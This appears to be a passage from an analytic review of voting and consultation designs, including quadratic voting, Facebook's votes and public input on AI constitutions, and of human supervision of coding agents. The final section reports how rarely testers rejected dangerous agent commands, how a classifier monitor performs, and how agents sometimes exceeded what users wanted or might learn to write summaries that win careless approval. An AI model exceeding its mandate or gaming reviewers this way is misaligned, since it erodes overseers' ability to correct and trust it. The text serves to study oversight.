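The workload scores do not support any firm conclusion. Scores varied so much within each group that a difference of eight points is only about one standard error. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with the plain screen reported less load on average with 24 options than with six. The researchers suggest that some people coped with the long list by settling for good-enough answers, in which case a low workload score would be a bad sign.

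The behavioural differences are better established. People with the sorting screen spent about 6 seconds longer per option than people with the plain list on the short survey (94% interval 1 to 11) and nearly 7 seconds longer on the long one (3.7 to 9.4). On the long survey, they also moved past about nine fewer options on the screen while setting their votes for each one. People in both groups changed their votes about 39 times.

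Cheng and colleagues interpret this as deeper engagement, but the measurements may have a simpler explanation. The extra time includes the sorting step, and people move less far through a list when similar options are already side by side. The main evidence for deeper thinking comes from the interviews. With 24 options, nine of the ten people who sorted first described weighing many causes or their wider effects on society, compared with three of the ten who used the plain list. These accounts are useful, but one researcher coded them all, and people who spend longer on a task may have more to say about it.

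Sorting also doesn't make the arithmetic any easier. Five of the 40 participants were confused about how the budget, the votes and the result were related, even though they had passed the quiz. Some people took their starting point from the tutorial, which happened to use four votes as its example.

### A simpler ballot in California

Casella and Sanchez compared quadratic voting with a simpler system called storable votes. In the version they used, a voter casts one regular vote on each proposal and can add one bonus vote to any one of them. Voters don't have to do any arithmetic, and the bonus vote still shows which proposal matters most to them.

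In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, police checks on immigration status, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote on each and divided 100 points among the four by importance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two systems.

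They thought the full quadratic rule too hard to explain in a quick online survey, so participants chose one of four kinds of ballot:

| Ballot | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This keeps the central idea that concentrating votes reduces a person's total influence. It also removes the leftover credits, but it forces people to give equal weight to every proposition they vote on.

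Even so, 40% of participants chose the single red vote, although the theory, applied to their own points, implied that only 24% should have. They may have misjudged how much influence they were giving up, or believed that an extra-strong vote would be more likely to decide a close result. Satisficing may also have contributed, because the red ballot takes the least work, with only one proposition to pick. With storable votes, 74% of participants put the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points.

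Both systems produced the same winners as majority voting on all four propositions. The closest result was on the immigration proposition, which lost 136 to 130 under majority voting and 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Because one election is weak evidence, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group of participants. They scored each result on a scale where 0% is the average for random decisions and 100% means every proposition goes to the side that gave it more points.

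When the simulated voters used their real ballots, storable votes achieved 29% of the possible improvement over majority voting, and quadratic voting achieved 64%. These figures are not directly comparable, because majority voting already scored 94% in the quadratic voting group and 71% in the storable votes group. The researchers then combined the groups and modelled how people would vote under each system. Average scores were 97% for quadratic voting, 94% for storable votes and 89% for majority voting, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

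The minority sometimes won when it should not have. With the real ballots, overall satisfaction fell in 36% of the simulated quadratic elections that had at least one minority victory, and in 28% of those with storable votes. Giving quadratic voters regular votes as well would have reduced such mistakes but made the system more like storable votes, which leads Casella and Sanchez to ask whether the gains justify the complexity. In an earlier version, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), they call the simplicity of storable votes "a strong argument in its favor".

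That version also simulates complete confusion, in which people voted for the side they preferred on each proposition but picked at random where to use their bonus vote or which ballot to take. Average satisfaction was then about the same as under majority voting, so this kind of confusion wastes the extra information but doesn't make the result worse on average. Confusion that leans in one direction could do more damage. In the storable-votes group, supporters of the immigration proposition gave it more points in total than opponents did, but opponents used more bonus votes on it and widened their lead from 4 votes to 11. Only a few people account for the difference, so it may be chance.

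The researchers removed 18 of the 324 people in the storable-votes group and 10 of the 323 in the quadratic group. Those removed had left the survey unfinished, failed an attention check, or spent their bonus or red vote on a proposition they had abstained on. The colour-coded ballot therefore does not seem to have made people give up, but it is much easier than dividing 100 credits.

### Ballots with more than a hundred options

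Real quadratic ballots have been far longer than those in the experiments. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had to prioritize 107 bills. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that bills with a combined cost of more than $120 million were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each member had chosen 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

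This time, each of the 41 members received 100 credits. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, nobody spent all their credits on one bill, and many spread their votes thinly across many bills. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin, and Hansen was pleased with how clearly the favourites stood out.

The lawmakers had software to calculate the costs, though Hansen said some "had to remind themselves what a square was". They also had a lot to read. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people using the plain list of 24 options took about 19 seconds per option. At that rate, 107 bills would take 33 minutes, or 53 minutes at the slower pace of the sorting screen. The Colorado Sun notes that House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber and may not have known many of the Senate's. This would be material difficulty, which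 a better screen can't remove.

Low vote totals did not always mean low support. Referendums on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds received few votes, and Hansen thought his colleagues had saved their credits because they expected leaders to fund these measures anyway. The formula fails in this situation because a vote for a certain winner has no effect. Leaders could correct for this because they knew the politics and the poll was only advisory. An automated system that relied on the totals alone would have ranked two of the session's most significant proposals near the bottom.

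Colorado's Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, partly because they worried about faults in the new software. Their budget lead, Rachel Zenzinger, found ranking "more straightforward" and thought it led to a similar outcome. The two chambers had different members, so nobody can tell which method worked better.

RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, later simplified the software. Its *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes animated blocks that represent credits, a table of contents for long ballots, and a practice poll about sports teams for officials in the state's executive branch. The legislature's polls ran into a different problem in January 2024, when a judge ruled that their anonymous voting broke the state's open-meetings law, as the foundation's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* explains.

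When Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon opened its vote to the public, Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, hoped that quadratic voting would bring the results closer to people's needs (Tang and Peng, 2019, *“Quadratic Voting” and “Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax”*). The ballot that year listed 136 proposals. At the pace of Cheng and colleagues' participants, considering all of them in a plain list would take 42 minutes, so most voters probably looked at only a few.

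The Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票結果 公告* ("Results of the public quadratic vote") reports that 10,713 people took part in 2020 and 9,536 of them voted. The other 11% apparently signed in without voting, perhaps because the ballot put them off or they only wanted to look. Its *2023民眾平方投票 公告* (2023) reports 6,824 participants for that year. Publicity and the appeal of the proposals could easily explain the fall, and neither announcement shows how many people left before signing in.

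Intense support in the 2020 results is also hard to interpret. A proposal to classify customs tariffs with AI received 117 votes from 38 people, while one for products that reduce plastic received 90 votes from 65 people. Perhaps the tariff proposal mattered a lot to a few people who work with customs rules, the kind of minority quadratic voting is meant to help. But 13 friends of the team could also have produced 117 votes by buying nine each, for 81 points per person. According to the handbook of the Presidential Hackathon (2020), the organisers limited the effect of such campaigns by giving the public vote a weight of 30% and the judges 70% in the first selection, and by leaving later rounds to the judges alone.

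### Whether the extra information is worth the effort

On a short survey, the loss of participants is probably a minor problem. Suppose opinion is evenly split among the 68% who would finish a rating scale, and only 65% finish the quadratic version, as in Quarfoot and colleagues' experiment. Even if everyone who gave up held the same view, support for the opposite view among the rest would rise only from 50% to 52.3% (34 out of 65). Leftover credits and single votes that take only one credit could easily distort the result more than that.

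Long ballots are riskier, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. Cheng and colleagues studied people who had come to a laboratory, where a researcher explained the rule until they understood it, so the study could not show who would have given up at home. Cheng and colleagues recommend quadratic surveys for short lists or important decisions, with enough time for people to think.

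How much an organisation gains also depends on how unevenly people care. In the Californian simulations, quadratic voting improved on majority voting by eight points, and the bonus vote alone provided five of them. A company asking its users which of four changes to make to a chatbot could reasonably start with the bonus vote.

With a hundred possible changes, the company could first ask users to choose a shortlist and then hold a quadratic vote on it. But an ordinary vote would choose the shortlist by number of supporters, so it could eliminate a change that a small group badly needs, such as better support for screen readers, before anyone could buy a second vote for it. The company could reduce this risk without adding any arithmetic by reserving a few places on the shortlist for options that many of their supporters name as their top priority.

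## Public votes and consultations on platform and AI rules

A company that asks the public about its rules may offer a choice between whole legal documents, leaving each voter to work out what accepting one of them would change. Facebook held three such votes between 2009 and 2012. Anthropic and OpenAI have since consulted people about the rules for their AI models, but both recruited participants and gave them much shorter material to judge.

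### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. When users protested, the company backed down and announced that they could comment on later policy changes and, if interest was high enough, vote on them. Facebook (2009) promised to treat a result as binding if more than 30% of active users voted. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, explain that a vote required 7,000 comments, and that an active user was anyone who had logged in during the previous 30 days.

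The first vote, in April 2009, did not require 7,000 comments. Facebook users chose between the old terms and new documents that included the voting system. The second vote, in June 2012, was on revisions to Facebook's user agreement and data policy. It followed a campaign by the privacy activist Max Schrems, whose website helped people post the required comments. In December 2012 users voted on a package that would end the voting system, let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram, and change the controls on who could message whom.

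The figures in the table come from Ortutay's *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009), the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). Some of the user numbers and percentages come from Engelmann and colleagues.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 200 million | over 900 million | 1.06 billion |
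| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 318 million |
| Votes cast | over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Share for the new documents | 74% | 13% | 12% |

Facebook adopted the new documents all three times, so the December vote was the last. Elliot Schrage, its vice president for communications, had explained the reasons for ending the votes a few weeks earlier in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012). He argued that triggering votes by the number of comments had rewarded quantity over quality, and noted that Facebook had become a publicly traded company that answered to regulators around the world. Users could still comment on changes for seven days and question the chief privacy officer.

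### Why so few people voted

The documents were hard to compare. In 2009 Facebook condensed almost 40 pages of terms into fewer than six, but voters still had to work out how the new text differed from the old. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), this meant reading the two side by side or consulting a confusing third document, and would take an hour.

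The voting procedure also took some work. Guynn (2012), in *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote*, explained that people could not vote from their own Facebook page. They had to follow a link in an email or find the voting app, open a page about the vote, press a button, and then choose "proposed documents" or "existing documents". Anyone who reached the page would have found the remaining steps easy. Guynn also summarized the three changes in the December package in a few plain sentences, so most of the reading was probably unnecessary.

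But a summary gives its writer a lot of influence. Guynn told readers that Facebook wanted to loosen restrictions on who could message them. Schrage's announcement described the same change as new filters for managing incoming messages, and it did not mention sharing data with affiliates. Engelmann and colleagues recommend letting several outside groups publish competing summaries, which would make such omissions easier to spot but would also give voters more to read.

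Many users may never have heard of the votes. In 2009 Facebook offered the ballot in several languages and advertised it across the site, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. But Julius Harper, who had co-founded a protest group against the earlier terms, told Ortutay that not everyone knew what was going on. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* objects that Facebook would notify only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. The article seems to be about the June 2012 vote, because it reports 290,000 votes a day before the close, and the December vote had passed that figure five days before it closed.

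Schrage said that Facebook told users about the December vote through emails and news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from that period and found complaints that the notice had gone to a spam folder or been seen a day late. People who comment on a governance page are not typical users. Still, Facebook knew how to reach people. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million users in which its messages raised turnout in the 2010 US congressional elections. The experiment is causal evidence that reminders can work, but most people already knew about that election and considered it important.

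The 30% threshold was probably out of reach whatever Facebook did. Few people consider a website's small print important, and after 2009 they could also guess that the result would not be binding. If every vote in June 2012 had come from the governance page's 2 million followers, their turnout would have been 17%. So even if Facebook had notified all its users, and they had all cared as much as people who choose to follow a page about site rules, turnout would have fallen well short of the threshold.

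The three votes cannot show how much each of these factors mattered, because nobody changed one while holding the others constant. The number of votes nearly doubled between June and December 2012, but by then Facebook was emailing users, the press was paying attention, and users were about to lose the right to vote.

The published figures also measure only turnout. To show how many people gave up on the documents, Facebook would have had to report how many opened the voting page and left without voting. Some of those who did choose one of the two options may not have known what they were accepting or rejecting.

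### Who had a reason to vote or comment

The turnout rule gave opponents more reason to vote than supporters. In December 2012, a user who liked the proposed changes could get them without voting, because turnout below 30% left the decision to Facebook. Voting for the changes could even backfire by helping turnout reach 30%, which would let a majority block them. Opponents had to vote to have any chance of blocking them. The real split among users is unknown, but if the people who followed the issue had been evenly split, and half of the opponents but only 7% of the supporters had voted, the result would have been 88% against, as it was in December.

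Voters also had to accept or reject the whole package. Someone who welcomed the new message filters but wanted to keep the right to vote could not express both opinions.

The comments were even harder to interpret. Engelmann and colleagues found that many were copies of a prepared text, and that others were legal declarations forbidding Facebook to use the writer's data. Many of the people who posted these declarations wrongly believed that Facebook owned whatever they posted, and they seem to have thought that a declaration would protect them. They completed the form, but the procedure could not give them that protection. Schrage was right that the system rewarded quantity, but it did so because Facebook's own rule allowed a vote only if there were at least 7,000 comments, regardless of how thoughtful they were or whether they were identical.

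It is unclear whether the thoughtful comments had any effect. Schrage credited comments with improving the wording on affiliates and privacy controls, but Engelmann and colleagues thought comments had little or no influence on the decisions.

### Voting on one statement at a time

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which an AI model compares possible answers against a list of written principles called a constitution. The model's choices largely replace the judgments of harmfulness that human raters make in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the choices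 of crowdworkers.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the project, a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers set this number in advance, so it can't be compared with Facebook's turnout. They excluded anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

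Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since a survey had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But the other 42% did not. The filter probably produced more meaningful answers, but it excluded the people who would have found the questions hardest, which biases the sample if their views differ from everyone else's.

Participants voted through Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements written by other participants, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree, or pass if they were unsure. They did not have to divide a budget of credits, as in quadratic voting, or interpret a price, as in a prediction market. People could add their own statements after voting on 30, or on all the available ones if there were fewer. Huang and colleagues introduced this minimum to reduce duplicates and nonsense.

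The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each on average for 1,002 people and 35 each for the 1,094 people in the published chart of opinion groups. The average participant therefore voted on roughly an eighth of the 275 statements that were eventually open to voting. This made the task manageable, but nobody had to consider the constitution as a whole or decide what should happen when two principles conflict.

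### From votes to a constitution

The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, because participants in pilots that began with an empty list were often confused and made out-of-scope proposals. Seven of the 21 drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that these examples affected the result much, since so many others had been added by the end. But under the minimum-vote rule, the first participants had to vote on all 21 before they could write anything, and they may have imitated what they saw.

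Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept about a quarter. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others where they could. They also removed proposals they thought training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Participants had no chance to dispute this judgment about what a 2023 chatbot could do.

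Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one of 708 people and one of 386. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agreed:

consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing).

A statement with 85% support in both groups scores 0.72. One with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores only 0.67, although slightly more people support it overall. The score therefore gives the smaller group some protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is reasonable for even smaller minorities, because a statement can score 0.81 when a tenth of each group strongly opposes it. The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

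A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. If 20% of each group passed on a statement because it was hard to understand, and everyone else agreed with it, it would have scored 0.64 and missed the cutoff of 0.723, even though nobody opposed it. Difficult wording can therefore look like a lack of support. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but they published the anonymised votes so that others could.

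The researchers chose the cutoff to obtain 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two constitutions would be comparable and the training would be likely to work. Chance must have decided some of the borderline cases. Each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes on average, about 49 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups has a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, just below the cutoff.

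Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This step can change some of the meaning. A participant who votes for a ban on some behaviour may want the AI never to do it, but if the instruction is to choose the answer that does it least, one answer is still chosen when both are bad. The finished constitution had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

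### What the trained model showed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and random seed, so differences between the models are good evidence of the constitutions' effects. The models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, with a relatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful, and gave the model trained on Anthropic's constitution a small advantage in harmlessness, equivalent to winning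 about 53 comparisons in 100.

On a test built from opinion polls, the public model's answers matched those of Americans less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, as the principles on impartiality would suggest. The people who voted may have cared more about having a chatbot that keeps out of politics than one that shares their views. The public model was more forthcoming on factual questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

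These results don't show that the model obeyed the principles people had voted for. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow any particular principle. The results also don't show that consulting the public reduced the bias, since an expert who added a principle about disability might have reduced it just as much. No comparison group voted on longer texts, so the project can't show how much the short statements helped.

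The participants mostly agreed with one another, which Huang and colleagues consider encouraging for public involvement in AI. However, people can easily agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about whether a particular answer is respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour.

### Ranking answers instead of reading the rules

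OpenAI took that approach in a study of its Model Spec, the long document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language, and they didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and ranked and commented on four possible answers to each prompt. Participants also scored the researchers' criteria for judging the answers and added criteria of their own.

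OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of answers. If so, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, and a person who swapped only two neighbouring answers in the model's list of four would agree 83% of the time. The biggest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

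OpenAI notes that the Model Spec can be read in several ways and that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect preferences the model had already learned, so the 80% figure does not show that people endorse 80% of the document. OpenAI could measure this effect by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with a very different document.

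Ranking answers is easier than reading a long policy, but someone then has to work out what rule the rankings imply. A participant who ranks a one-sided political speech above a refusal may think that an AI should always write such speeches, or may only have found the refusal rude. OpenAI tried two ways of drafting proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' comments. Only the researcher noticed that people would want the AI to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

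OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some adopted changes only clarified the wording of principles that participants already agreed with. The reviewers considered risks that a person ranking four answers would not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also says that participants judged erotica, for example, without weighing it against children's safety or emotional reliance on the AI. These objections are reasonable, but they left the decision with OpenAI and limited participants to supplying evidence for it. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood their views.

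Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda because they could write their own statements. OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers, so a participant who cared most about privacy or cost could raise it only when commenting on something else. But OpenAI's participants could see what a rule might mean in practice. A consultation could combine both approaches by letting people propose principles, showing them answers that follow each one, and asking them to confirm the final wording.

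More recent work has involved far more people but sought less specific guidance. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes for 48% of respondents, and 64% feared that AI would take jobs. The large sample makes random error very small, but respondents who feared job losses did not say what a chatbot should do about them.

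### Understanding and trust in a voting system

A participant in either company's project could not easily check what had happened to their answers. Selene, an electronic voting system, addresses part of this problem by giving each voter a private tracking number after the count. The organisers publish every tracking number with its vote, so voters can find and check their own. Because people could sell their votes and use the number as proof, Selene also lets a voter produce a false tracking number that points to whatever vote the buyer wanted.

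In *Intelligo ut Confido*, Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues tested whether people understand this. In a first pilot, all five participants rushed through in under five minutes without watching the explanatory video or trying the false number. The researchers then made the steps compulsory. In the main study, 300 people in the United Kingdom were offered a four-minute video, completed a tutorial in which they had to check a vote and create a false number, and answered questions about how far they trusted the system.

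The 300 participants then played a game in which a vote buyer offered 70 pence for a tracking number showing the vote the buyer wanted, and they earned 30 pence for keeping their own vote. The best strategy was to vote as they wished and send the buyer a false number. Only 54 did so, although all 300 had created a false number a few minutes earlier, so completing the steps evidently did not guarantee that people understood them.

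The 54 had given the system an average trust score of 51.2 out of 80, compared with 45.8 for the others (p = 0.026). This correlation may exist because understanding the system makes people trust it. But people who already trust a system may also pay more attention to its explanation, and familiarity with technology could increase both understanding and trust.

The game was also an imperfect test of understanding. Someone who knew how the false number worked might still refuse to deal with a vote buyer, and two people explained the mechanism correctly without using it. Others may have found the best strategy by luck, since 22 of the 54 said they were confused and only 17 gave reasons that showed they understood. If the test misclassified some people at random, the real difference in trust is probably larger than the measured one. Researchers could test whether understanding increases trust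 by giving a random half of participants a better explanation and comparing the two halves.

*An Investigation into the Usability of Electronic Voting Systems for Complex Elections*, by Budurushi, Renaud and colleagues, examines local elections in the German state of Hesse, where the ballot can list more than 450 candidates. A voter in Darmstadt has 71 votes and can give up to three to one candidate, spread them across parties, and cross out names on a party's list. Officials apply "healing rules" to save ballots that voters' mistakes would otherwise make invalid. For example, if someone gives 75 votes to one party's candidates, officials count 71.

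A voting machine can catch such errors earlier. Budurushi and colleagues tested one that tells voters whether their ballot is valid, then prints it for them to check and put in the box. The researchers secretly altered the printed ballots, for instance by replacing a candidate, to see who would notice. They report that their design helped people complete their tasks, including checking the ballot, without making the process slower or less satisfying, though they call this an initial investigation that needs larger samples. But voters who trusted the machine were unlikely to check the printout, and they missed the changes.

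## People supervising deployed AI systems

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions in a day, while a voter checking a printed ballot has one document to read. Each action the supervisor approves takes effect immediately. Most of the evidence about this work comes from coding agents, which write and run software in response to requests in ordinary language.

### What a coding agent asks of its user

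Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete inactive accounts from a company's customer database. The agent proposes a plan, which the developer can accept, change or reject. It then asks permission for individual actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer can also follow the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it runs and the web pages it opens, and stop it at any point. At the end, the developer reviews the new code.

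| Decision | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Accept the plan | Whether the steps solve the right problem, and what they leave out |
| Allow a command | What it does, which data it affects, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Stop the agent | What it has done so far, and whether an unexpected step is a mistake |
| Accept the result | Whether the code does what it should, what else changed, and what the tests would miss |

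Answering a permission prompt takes only a yes or a no, so most of the difficulty is in understanding the action under review. In the example, the developer has to notice that a command will delete records from the live database rather than the test copy, and the only clue may be a server name.

Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking for approval of a type of command, and many have done so for programs such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything on the computer, so this permission covers far more than its name suggests.

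### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reading 200 prompts a day carefully, at 20 seconds each, would take more than an hour.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans they saw. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

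A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 99.5% of commands, only slightly fewer than someone who approves them all without reading the prompts. To tell the two apart, researchers have to know which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command in a permission prompt. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks an agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

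Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline but not most of the misses, because testers who were still fresh missed 83%. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Asking testers afterwards what the command would have done could have separated these two explanations. The decline could also be partly a selection effect, if people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

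Human review added very little to the classifier. Testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, versus 89.0% for auto mode alone. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic also wrote there that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

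In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Users may reject plans more often than commands partly because a plan is easier to judge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how experienced developers divide their attention. The researchers interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers did not watch anyone work, so their findings depend on what people said they did.

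Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, and worked out plans with the agent, often splitting a job into parts they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, for which they used several shortcuts.

One approach was to judge the work by its plan. In the database example, the plan might be to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years. If the code counts only website logins, it will also delete the accounts of customers who use only the phone app, even though the plan was sound.

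Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But an agent that didn't account for the phone app in its code may not account for it in its tests either, and then every test will pass. One participant thought people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But they would then have to think of every case the tests should cover, which may be as hard as reading the code.

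Developers also took the shortcut of skimming function names, the agent's summary or a diagram it had drawn. They trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when the answers matched, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

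Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers find other people's code harder to read than their own, and they may have to reread all of it after each correction. Reading 500 lines once and then again after each of four rounds of corrections adds up to 2,500 lines. One participant still approved every line, because colleagues would rely on this person to know how the code worked.

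The interviews are good evidence that skilled people use these shortcuts, but they can't show how often errors get through as a result. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Watching an agent matters more when it works alone for longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the heaviest users let Claude Code run for more than 40 minutes.

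### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

A supervisor who returns to an agent after 40 minutes may not know what it has changed or why. They may lack situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts and understanding what they imply. Claude Code's auto mode can weaken situation awareness even when the mode works well, because a classifier checks actions that the user would otherwise review. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. The user then has to make difficult decisions after missing many of the steps that led to them.

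Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and use agents makes oversight even harder. An agent's user is trying to finish a job while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can examine them, so the user begins to approve them by habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and so becomes less able to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency.

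They add that poor supervision could also affect later models if developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent acted well. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 98% of safe commands and, like Anthropic's testers, 86% of dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.9%. A model trained on such approvals would learn very little about safety, and might learn to write summaries that people approve without much thought.

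Research on automation gives good reason to expect supervisors' attention to lapse, and the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this. The claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills over months or years has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a different task from supervising agents. They also cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Passi is an author of both papers, and the interviews took place only once, so they can't show a decline in skill.

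Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even a slow decline would matter. But some people may become better supervisors with practice. In the usage study that Digital Watch describes, experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they had learned when to pay attention. They may also have interrupted more because they had given up the chance to refuse an action beforehand.

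Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of aids:

| Aid | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent asks only about important actions, or presents related changes together |
| Monitoring of reviews | The employer plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and practice | Developers regularly do the task without AI |
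| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design of the role | The reviewer has no stake in getting the work approved |

Some of these aids could interfere with others. Extra questions make people think, but too many would bring back the fatigue that reducing the number of prompts was meant to relieve. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measurements instead of their judgment. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Nobody has yet tested the full set on people supervising agents.

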